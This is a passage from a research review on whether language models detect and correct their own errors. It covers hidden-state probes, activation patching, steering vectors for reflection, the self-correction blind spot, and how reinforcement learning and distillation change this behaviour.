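The gains over plain voting were modest but appeared on every model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Within MATH-500, the check added 0.2 points on the easiest problems and 2.0 on the hardest, where votes are most often wrong. The AIME result is less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so a five-point gain is one or two problems.

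The interpreter will catch bad arithmetic but may miss a misunderstanding of the problem. If a solution starts from the wrong equation, a program based on it can reproduce the wrong answer, which then gets the extra votes. The language model that writes the programs could also make the same mistake on many problems, which by Wilson and colleagues' argument would do more harm than scattered failures.

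Tool checks might prevent the collapse to 0 if they start early enough. A program that computed 68.4 grams would not support an answer of 0, so solutions that reported 68.4 would gain votes. But once every sample answers 0, no weighting can change the winner, because there are no other answers to weight.

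## Whether models detect their own errors internally

A model that could detect its errors from its own hidden states would not need to sample many answers for a majority vote or run an interpreter to check its work. But a hidden state may reflect only the preference that produced the answer, in which case it gives the model little reason to reconsider.

### First-order and second-order confidence

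Psychologists face the same question about people, who quickly notice many of their own slips in simple laboratory tasks. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare several models of how this could work. In their example, a person judges whether a pattern is moving right or left. The brain receives a noisy signal $X_{\text{act}}$, which averages $+1$ for rightward motion and $-1$ for leftward motion, and the person answers "right" if the signal is positive. In a first-order model, the same signal also determines confidence. If both directions are equally likely and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, confidence in the answer is

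$$z = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X_{\text{act}}|/\sigma^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a signal of 0.5 gives a confidence of 73%, and a signal of 0 gives 50%. Confidence can't fall below 50%, because a signal that favoured "left" would have made the person answer "left".

A second-order model adds another signal, $X_{\text{conf}}$, related but not identical to the first. The person combines this signal with the action just taken to estimate the chance that the action was right. A person who answers "right" can then realise that this was probably a mistake if the second signal strongly favours "left". The more closely the two signals agree, the fewer errors the person can detect.

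Fleming and Daw also describe a simpler possibility, the postdecisional model, in which evidence keeps arriving after the choice. If the first signal is $+0.5$ and a later one is $-1.5$, the total is $-1$ and confidence in "right" drops to 12%. Postdecisional and second-order models can both detect errors, so we can't tell which one applies from error detection alone.

On the first-order account, a language model's confidence is the probability it gave to the answer's tokens. If the model always picks the most likely answer, this signal can never favour a different one. It can still indicate that the chosen answer is probably wrong when there are many possible answers. For example, if a model gives one answer a 30% chance and seven others 10% each, the first is the best candidate, but by the model's own probabilities it is 70% likely to be wrong.

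### Answer, verify, revise

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for a second-order signal in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They told the model to answer 7,227 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and rate its confidence, without giving any reasoning. Most answers were one to three tokens long. In a second prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked whether it was correct (Y or N). In a third, they showed it the answer and the verdict and asked what it believed the correct answer was.

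Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The published significance test implies that the model corrected about 310 answers, roughly 18% of those it first got wrong, and changed about 40 right answers to wrong ones, less than 1% of those it first got right. Yet it endorsed 68% of its wrong answers and 98% of its right ones. If "N" is counted as reporting an error, $d'$ is 1.67 and $c$ is +1.34, which means the model distinguishes wrong answers from right ones fairly well but seldom reports an error.

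The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged as errors and 27% of those it had just called correct. It had called so many wrong answers correct that these made up 38% of the wrong answers it changed. About a third of the changes to wrong answers produced a correct answer, whether or not the model had flagged the error.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the improvement can't come from lucky sampling, because the model always chose its most likely answer. They conclude that it must come from an evaluation that ranks the answers differently. But the first prompt prohibited reasoning, while the third did not, and many second answers contained some. Part of the 3.7-point gain may therefore come from being allowed to reason. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in Self-Refine, where the first prompt was unclear. A fairer comparison would ask the question again in the third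 prompt's wording without showing the first answer.

On a subset of 1,929 questions, the model endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, and 2% of unrelated ones. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it favours its own answers. However, the model's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while the other wrong answers mostly come from questions it could answer, which may have made them easier to reject. To isolate a bias toward its own work, a test would have to present the same error once as the model's and once as someone else's.

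### What the hidden state predicts

Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at the line break just after the answer. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so this one can reflect the question and answer but not the request to verify them. The table compares the probe at layer 30 of 62 with the best combination of behavioural measures, such as stated confidence and the probability of the answer's tokens:

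| Outcome to predict | Cases | Behavioural AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on any answer | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict on a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a wrong answer changes | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts which answers the model will flag, among answers that are all wrong. This shows that the model's verdict is largely settled before it reads the request for one, but not that it internally recognises the 68% of errors it judges correct. The paper also gives 0.892 for what seems to be the same comparison, which is still well above the behavioural figure.

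The evidence against a first-order account comes from wrong answers, where the probability of the answer's tokens barely predicts the verdict (0.53) but stated confidence predicts it fairly well (0.70). However, token probability also depends on wording, since a model may be sure of a fact and unsure how to phrase it. Agreement between repeated answers would better measure how strongly the model favours one answer. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) finds that models trained to predict their own accuracy rely heavily on this agreement. But a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and this signal can't distinguish the two, which may be why Gemma endorsed so many errors.

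*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the related point that confidence can track accuracy using first-order evidence alone. Even if Gemma's verdicts draw on something more, the results fit a postdecisional model as well as a second-order one. The line break comes after the answer, so Gemma has had more computation in which to evaluate it. Fleming and Daw's theory suggests that comparing confidence ratings given before and after an answer could separate the two models, because in a second-order model the act of answering itself provides information about whether the answer is right.

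### How weak 0.614 is

An AUROC of 0.614 is better than chance, but far too low for a user to know which corrections to trust. If a third of revisions succeed and the probe's scores follow bell curves, about 41% of revisions in the higher-scoring half would succeed, compared with 26% in the lower-scoring half.

Predicting whether a model's second answer is right may not require much information from the hidden state. As a control, Kumaran and colleagues made this prediction using the words and lengths of the question and first answer, and got an AUROC of 0.585. If that figure covers the same 856 revisions as the probe's result, the probe does very little better than this control.

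The probe did better elsewhere, reaching 0.679 for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia and 0.862 for Gemma on MNLI, where the model must label one sentence as entailing, contradicting or neutral toward another. MNLI has only three labels, so a model that drops a wrong one has two left. On GPT-4o's planted errors, the probe predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. Correcting these errors mainly requires knowing the answer, so the probe may be measuring knowledge of the topic.

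Kumaran and colleagues did control for such knowledge by sampling 20 more answers to each question and counting how many were right. The probe still improved their predictions. But this analysis appears to cover all answers, most of which were right and never changed, so it doesn't show what the 0.614 reflects.

### Testing whether the model uses the signal

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. The probe learns to predict labels, so it may find a pattern that no later layer uses. Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

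Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the input representations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so the model could no longer tell which answer it was judging. Across 1,000 questions, $d'$ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer, and let the model compute everything after it as usual:

| Restored token | Layer | $d'$ | Share of the loss recovered |
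|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 | about 100% |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 | 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | about 107% |

Probes could predict the verdict from two tokens between the line break and the end of the prompt, but restoring those tokens had no effect. So the tokens contained information about the verdict that, at least in this test, had no influence.

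The researchers also ran the opposite test, leaving the answer intact and replacing one hidden state with an average. Replacing the state at the line break made no difference, but replacing the one at the last token of the answer lowered $d'$ to −0.21 at layer 22. At layer 27, replacing both states lowered $d'$ to 0.31, compared with 0.82 for the last answer token alone. The line break can therefore carry information that drives the verdict, but the model can use other routes when that state is replaced.

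This partly answers the objection to probes. It is still unclear whether the hidden state at the line break contains a judgement of the answer or just the answer. Restoring that state also restores any information it contains about the answer, which later layers could use to compute a new judgement.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how models produce the confidence they state in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They took the hidden state at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted it after the answer to a different question. This lowered the model's stated confidence, while inserting a state from a high-confidence answer raised it. Because the inserted state came from a different answer, only something more general, such as an estimate of confidence, could have had this effect. Steering vectors also shifted stated confidence when applied at the line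 break, but not when applied at the token from which the model generates its answer.

The later paper reports no such swap for the Y or N verdict. It does not show whether the verdict causes the revision, since a doubtful answer might lead to both the verdict and the revision. The third prompt contains the verdict as text, so researchers could test this by replacing "N" with "Y".

### Probes on reasoning models

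Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and from five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They split each trace at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each part and compare it with the correct answer. A small probe then used the last hidden state of each part to predict whether that intermediate answer was right.

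The probes' AUROC was above 0.7 on nearly every test and often much higher. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, it was 0.84. A probe trained on logic puzzles still reached 0.74 on MATH, although its probability estimates became much less reliable. Probes trained on mathematics did worse on the puzzles, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.63.

The model's internal states contained some information about whether an answer would be right before the model had finished writing it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% after a tenth of the paragraphs leading to an answer, about 69% halfway through, and 79% at its peak. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right. Calling every answer right would therefore score almost as well as the probe at its best. An early signal could also come from the difficulty of the problem, which the model can judge before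 it makes any mistake.

Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer at least an 85% chance of being right. This saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%, a difference of about two problems out of 500. Raising the threshold to 90% saved 19% of the tokens and left accuracy unchanged. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe with the same number of tokens.

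Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but fail to use this information. The first claim is well supported, at least for mathematics, but the second is less certain. A model may encode that its answer is right and still keep writing, because a reward for the final answer doesn't encourage it to stop. Jiang and colleagues also shortened traces without losing accuracy by waiting for the model's sampled answers to agree, so traces can be shortened without relying on a hidden signal. And the probe never raised accuracy above that of the full trace, as it might have if it had identified right answers that the model later abandoned.

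### Detecting an error or a hard problem

Problem difficulty complicates almost every probe result. A probe that recognises hard problems will give wrong answers worse scores on average, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe on Qwen2.5-3B that predicted, with an AUROC of 0.95, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. But using the probe to choose the best of 12 attempts at each problem gave an accuracy of only 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. A perfect choice would have scored 88%, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

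In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe gave wrong attempts higher error scores than right attempts at the same problem, across 18 problems. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, right attempts scored slightly higher, but with only 14 problems this could easily be chance.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to repair the errors. Removing the probe's "error" direction from the hidden states raised accuracy by at most four points. The smaller model gained up to three points but lost six at the strongest setting. Having the model retry every problem lowered accuracy by three points. When they used gold labels to limit retries to wrong answers, accuracy rose by only one point, so these models couldn't have repaired many errors even with perfect detection.

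Yuan and colleagues describe the signal as diagnostic, not causal. Their results support only the narrower claim that changing the signal does not make the reasoning correct. This is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' patching experiment, which changed the model's verdict about an answer without producing a better answer. Yuan and colleagues also tried blending in hidden states from correct solutions, but this made the output incoherent, so the test provides little evidence either way.

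Much of the information a probe uses may also be visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, predicted whether long traces from Qwen3 models were right. Hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.81, while eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, gave 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

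### Errors that agree with the text

Sometimes a model has the information it needs to detect an error but doesn't use it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to judge short solutions to addition problems. Most of the models usually caught an error when the equation and the conclusion gave different numbers, as when a solution stated that 5 + 8 = 16 but concluded that Jane has 13 apples. If both gave 16, the models could find the error only by checking the addition. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged only 12% of these cases correctly, and the other models struggled too, although all four could work out the right sum when completing the equation themselves.

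Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdict to certain attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. These heads, which the researchers call consistency heads, respond to whether the digits in the two places match. When the researchers replaced the output of six consistency heads with the same heads' output from a solution whose numbers disagreed, the model began to detect the repeated error. Replacing the output of six other heads did not have this effect.

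The models seem to check the digits before they have computed the correct sum. The heads that compare digits are in the lower and middle layers, but a probe could find the correct sum only in the higher layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the sum was available, into layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

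This also suggests that a written check could help even when the model has not detected an error internally. If a model writes "5 + 8 = 13" again, the result from its higher layers becomes text, which its lower layers can compare with the earlier 16.

Digit matching can't explain Gemma's verdicts on trivia, where the answer is a few words long and has no second copy to compare with. The models and tasks also differ greatly, so the results don't conflict. Still, both suggest that a model will miss the errors that fit best with everything else it has written or believes.

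### From short answers to long reasoning

Kumaran and colleagues chose trivia because there is no written reasoning for the model to revisit. This makes the hidden signal easier to isolate, but it leaves out one of the three parts of self-correction, locating the faulty step, because a two-word answer has no steps. They also prompted the model for a verdict each time, whereas a model in the middle of a proof has to start checking unprompted. They suggest that reasoning models use the same kind of signal to decide when to backtrack, but they did not test this. Most of the confidence study's results also held for a reasoning model, Magistral Small, but that test used trivia too.

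Locating the error matters more as solutions get longer. Suppose each of 40 steps is right 90% of the time and any mistake ruins the solution. A model that learns only that its final answer is wrong has to start over, and needs about 68 attempts on average. A model that can always find the first wrong step and continue from there needs five or six. With 80 steps, the averages are about 4,600 and 10. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) proves a more general version of this result, in which the model needs only a reasonable probability of finding the first error after repeated failures. If it notices only errors in the second half of a solution, reviewing past attempts may be no better than starting again.

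Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes can find the decisive step in a wrong trace, after which almost no continuation reaches the right answer. They looked for this step by restarting the traces from many points, then trained probes on the 4B model to predict it. In ten runs, no single probe beat a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the trace alone, although an average of five probes did under one of two settings.

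Their probe for whether the final answer was right also missed 81% of the 8B model's wrong traces that had such a decisive step, compared with 47% of those from which the model could still have recovered at every point tested. But a differently trained probe that used the same hidden states gave lower scores to the traces with a decisive step. A probe's failure is therefore also weak evidence about the model, because the hidden states may contain information that the probe did not learn to detect.

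## Whether training builds new internal machinery or reuses old

If a base model's hidden states already contain a signal of some errors, training might only have to connect that signal to the words that begin a revision. Otherwise, training has to build the signal too.

"Adjusting internal representations" can mean three things. Training changes a model's weights, and the change lasts. When a model rereads its own text, the weights stay the same, but each new token adds to the context from which the model computes its next hidden states. An experimenter can also change a hidden state directly with a steering vector. Steering can show what a trained model responds to, but not how training produced the response.

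### A signal that comes before "wait"

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) showed that steering vectors can make models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 backtrack more or less often. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same backtracking direction in a base model. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1.

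The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. Both models then read these traces. For each model, Ward and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector from the hidden states at layer 10:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t\in P} h_t - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A} h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, $P$ contains tokens shortly before backtracking, and $A$ is a comparison set from all the traces. If one number in the hidden state averages 0.9 before backtracking and 0.2 overall, its entry in $v$ is 0.7. The vector worked best when computed from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The model hasn't yet written "wait" at that point, so the vector can't simply record the word's presence.

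The vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so they pointed in broadly the same direction. Adding either one to the distilled model's hidden states made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither had this effect on the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to backtrack in response to something the base model already represented.

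The base model's layer-10 vector seems to cause backtracking through later computation, rather than by directly raising the probability of "wait". To test for a direct effect, the researchers multiplied the vector by the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and found no significant boost to "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did favour these words but were worse at causing backtracking.

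The high cosine is not very surprising, since the two models share most of their training and read the same text with the same sentences marked. The shared direction could represent doubt, a dead end, or some other feature of text that tends to come before a change of approach. Random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, though much less than the vector did.

The direction is often active when the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals. Steering also made "wait" a less reliable sign of backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing the word as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the strongest setting checked. The experiment covers one model, which was trained on another model's traces and not directly with reinforcement learning,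 and it doesn't test whether the extra backtracking fixed any errors.

### Making a base model reflect

Ward and colleagues' base model may have appeared not to backtrack partly because they counted only "wait" and "hmm". Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in 0.6% of its MATH-500 solutions, sometimes using other words, such as "Reconsider". When they cut a distilled model's traces just before a "wait" and had the base model continue them, it reflected in 18.6% of cases.

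This result shows that the right context can bring out reflection in a base model, but the model may have been imitating the chatty style of the trace. A useful control would cut the same traces at points where the distilled model carried on without a "wait". If the base model reflected just as often there, it would not be responding to anything wrong in the reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues also built a steering vector $v$ by comparing the tokens just before "wait" with the same kinds of token, such as full stops, in passages without reflection. They changed the hidden state $h$ to

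$$\hat h = h + \alpha\, v\,\langle h, v\rangle$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens whatever the hidden state already contains along $v$, and a negative one weakens it. Strengthening it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8% and doubled the length of its solutions. Appending "wait" to the model's short answers lengthened them more than steering did but raised accuracy only to 46.0%. Steering improved a distilled 7B model much less, from 92.7% to 93.5%.

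So a base model can respond to a reflection vector, at least in the Qwen family. But the main results cover accuracy and length, not how many wrong steps the model repaired, and they include no random vector for comparison. A base model may stop too early or present its answer badly, and steering it toward longer solutions could help with both.

The same doubt applies to Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*. They gave two small models grade-school problems with flawed solutions already written out, and added a single word or symbol before the model continued:

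| Added text | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer", "Result" or "Output" (average) | 5.1% | 14.7% |
| A neutral symbol (average) | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| "Wait" | 36.0% | 58.7% |
| "Alternatively" | 47.0% | 68.4% |
| "Additionally" | 44.2% | 57.4% |

"Additionally" expresses no doubt, yet it worked better than "wait" for Qwen and about as well for Gemma. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the models writing more. The scoring also favours long responses, because a response counts as right if the correct number appears anywhere in it.

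Chang and colleagues computed steering vectors from these contrasts. Steering toward reflection raised accuracy less than adding a reflective word did, while steering away from it lowered accuracy more sharply. They conclude that reflection is easier to suppress than to induce, which is unsurprising in this test because a model that stops reasoning can just repeat the wrong answer in front of it.

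### Reinforcement learning and distillation compared

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, directly tested whether the way a model was trained matters by trying to rebuild nine reasoning models from their base models. They first used a sparse autoencoder (a small network that describes each hidden state with a few active features) to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained one steering vector per category to make the base model show that behavior.

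The resulting hybrid generates text with the base model and runs the reasoning model on the same text. When the two models predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. When they disagree, the reasoning model's hidden state selects a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model. If this closes most of the accuracy gap between the two models, the base model could already carry out the steps and mainly lacked a way to choose when to use them.

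The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for four models trained with reinforcement learning, while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. They recovered 11% for four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and about 20% for QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation gives it new ones.

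*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) supports the first half of this conclusion. Researchers trained a single steering vector at one layer without changing the model's weights. One vector has too few parameters to hold much new machinery, yet for many choices of layer it recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning.

Neither result is specifically about self-correction. The four reinforcement-learning models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, and Kou and colleagues found that the family's 32B model almost never writes "wait". The base model's score also depends heavily on the prompt template, so the hybrid may recover some of the gap just by finishing its answers and formatting them correctly.

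Distillation may teach a model a new response to an old signal. That would reconcile the 11% figure with Ward and colleagues' finding that a distilled model reuses that signal. It would also explain why their vector made the distilled model backtrack but had no effect on the base model.

### What suppressing reflection costs

If reflection doesn't help a model solve a problem, removing it should shorten the text without causing errors. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflection Steering* that a reflection vector also captures other differences between passages, such as their length and the reasoning they contain. Suppressing the vector could therefore damage useful reasoning as well as reduce reflection.

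They began with the difference between average hidden states in reflective and non-reflective text, and filtered out some of the noise. Next they removed the part that lay along the average hidden state of all the traces, which they treat as a stand-in for general reasoning. With the resulting direction $d$, scaled to length 1, they changed each hidden state at selected layers to

$$h' = h - (1-\alpha)\, d\,(d\cdot h)$$

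At $\alpha = 0.7$, this removes 30% of the component along $d$. The table adds results from Zhu and colleagues, who used a negative $\alpha$ in their own formula:

| Model | Test | Tokens saved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B (Zhu) | MATH-500 | 32% | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| Distilled 7B (Zhu) | AIME 2024 | 27% | 55.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Hu) | MATH-500 | 22% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
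| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Hu) | GPQA-Diamond | 21% | 71.9% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (Hu) | MATH-500 | 7% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B (Hu) | GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 57.6% | 56.1% |

A drop in accuracy from 92.7% to 91.2% is small in percentage points, but it means a fifth more errors. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hu and colleagues could rule out a change of more than one point on MATH-500, but not on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. On 500 fresh mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and the true loss could be as large as 1.7 points.

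Stronger suppression did more harm. Removing the whole component lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 93.5% on MATH-500 and 68.9% on GPQA-Diamond, and about 1% of its MATH-500 responses fell into repetitive loops. In a separate test on GPQA-Diamond, skipping the step that separates reflection from general reasoning raised the savings from 21% to 43% but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. This supports Hu and colleagues' argument that reflection and general reasoning are mixed, although an average hidden state contains anything reasoning traces have in common, including grammar and layout.

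These results fit the finding that most reflection is confirmatory. Suppressing reflective passages can shorten a model's text by a fifth with almost no loss in performance on familiar mathematics, but small, consistent losses elsewhere suggest that some of those passages were useful.

### The same error in someone else's words

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma accepted its own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers from GPT-4o, but the errors came from different questions. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, presented identical errors in both ways. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a flawed solution, and the model replies. In the other, the flawed solution appears as the beginning of the model's own response, and the model continues. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

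$$1-\frac{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in the user's text})}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when an error is in its own text rather than a user's. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of errors in a user's text but only 15% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to real mistakes in model-written mathematics solutions. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models could solve the same problems when the error was in the user's text.

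The gap may still come from where the error appears rather than from a blindness to errors. When the error is in a user's message, the model gets a new turn and can solve the problem from the beginning, whereas after completing its own answer it would naturally stop. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears.

The blind spot also looks smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui presented errors that models had left uncorrected as a user's errors, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to correct the rest, whether the errors appeared as their own or as a user's.

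### A direction for whose turn it is

To find what produces the gap, Tsui recorded the hidden state at the last token of each error. Tsui calls the average difference in this state between the two versions the conversational-role direction. The direction was similar across the three sets of problems, which suggests it doesn't depend on the content of the error.

Tsui then left the error in the model's own text but subtracted this direction at layer 13, which made the hidden state more like the one when the error comes from a user. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B generally recovered from more errors as the strength of the subtraction increased from 1 to 3, while subtracting a random direction had little effect. A direction computed on grade-school problems also worked on the other two sets.

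At a strength of 5, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before it corrected the error. It appeared to treat its own answer as a message to reply to. This is good evidence that the direction controls access to an existing ability, but that ability could just as well be answering the question again as checking the first answer.

Appending "wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without training. Adding "wait" barely moved the hidden state along the conversational-role direction, so it must work mostly through another mechanism. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on these problems from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 90.8%.

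Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In ordinary instruction data, the median example contains no correction markers such as "wait" or "however". In two collections of reasoning traces, the median is 30 and 170, though these examples are also much longer. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 traces from one of these collections reduced its average blind spot by 76.0%:

| Problems | Before | After 5,306 traces | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
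|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 82.9% | 8.8% | 49.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 97.1% | 34.7% | 13.4% |
| Real errors in harder mathematics | 88.9% | 21.2% | 0.5% |

More than 98% of the 5,306 traces were not about mathematics, so the model must have learned a general habit of continuing and correcting, not mathematics. This supports the idea that training can bring out an ability the model already has.

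This result doesn't show better error detection, because the benchmark, like Li's detection test, contains only errors. Inserting "wait" only after known errors also gives the model a hint, much like using the gold label to decide when earlier models should try again. The benchmark would need to include matching correct solutions to measure how many the same interventions spoil.

### When steering does not help

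Tsui's vector works on problems the model can usually solve if it starts again. Basu, Patel and colleagues had much less success with medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). The task was to recognise which of 400 patient messages and case descriptions needed urgent attention. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, although a probe on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

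The researchers tried four ways of using such internal information to correct missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model built around medical concepts that an experimenter can turn up or down. The others changed Qwen's hidden states:

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts, for comparison | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
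| Strengthening sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting the hidden state at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a steering vector at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The steering vector did best but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Strengthening the autoencoder features changed no decisions, perhaps because later layers compensated. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap between what a model knows and what it does.

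The gap is probably smaller than the reported 53 percentage points. That figure comes from subtracting the 45% of hazards Qwen flagged from the AUROC of 98.2%, but these numbers measure different things. A better program for reading Qwen's responses also raised the share flagged to 73%.

The probe may not show near-perfect medical knowledge either. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell these two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe scored 0.954 even at layer 3, so some of its success could well come from writing style.

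The study doesn't test self-correction, since the model never reviews an earlier answer. But it shows that researchers can find information in a hidden state and still fail to make the model use it. Yuan and colleagues had similar trouble with an "error" direction in mathematics. If training connects existing signals to behaviour, the connection may be more complicated than a single added vector.

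### Following the change through training

Most of these studies compare a model before and after training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on hidden states from all the checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout the run.

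The changes were gradual, strongest in the late layers, and substantial in only about ten features. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and the beginnings of new steps. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

Adding these features to the original model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2% when answers had to follow the required format, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when the format didn't matter, so the vector had mainly improved the format of the model's answers. A further 2,000 steps of training did improve the mathematics, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% regardless of format. The model also needed certain features for arithmetic, but adding those to the original model recovered little of the gain.

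This run supports the view that short training reuses existing machinery, with some real improvement later in training. But Du and colleagues did not track reflection, and they measured the changes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their measurements therefore can't show how the model came to respond to its own mistakes.

The case for reuse is reasonable but incomplete. Base models represent something that a distilled model uses to trigger backtracking, and models without reasoning training can recover from errors they would normally leave uncorrected. But none of these studies followed an error signal through a reinforcement learning run to see when it begins to cause corrections.

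OLMo-3 would be a good model for testing this, because its checkpoints are public and its use of "wait" became better at separating errors from correct steps during reinforcement learning. Researchers could train a probe to detect errors at each checkpoint and compare its performance with the model's use of "wait". If the probe did equally well throughout while the use of "wait" improved, the model would be making better use of a signal it already had. If the probe improved too, training would probably have strengthened the signal itself. Removing the signal at each checkpoint would show whether the corrections depended on it.

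## Whether written second thoughts follow changes of belief

If a model's "wait" depends on an internal sign of error, a reader might be able to track the model's uncertainty by reading its trace. This only works if written reversals coincide with changes in the answer the model is about to give, which researchers often call its belief. They estimate this belief from hidden states, or by cutting the trace short and making the model answer.

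### Answers the text has not revealed

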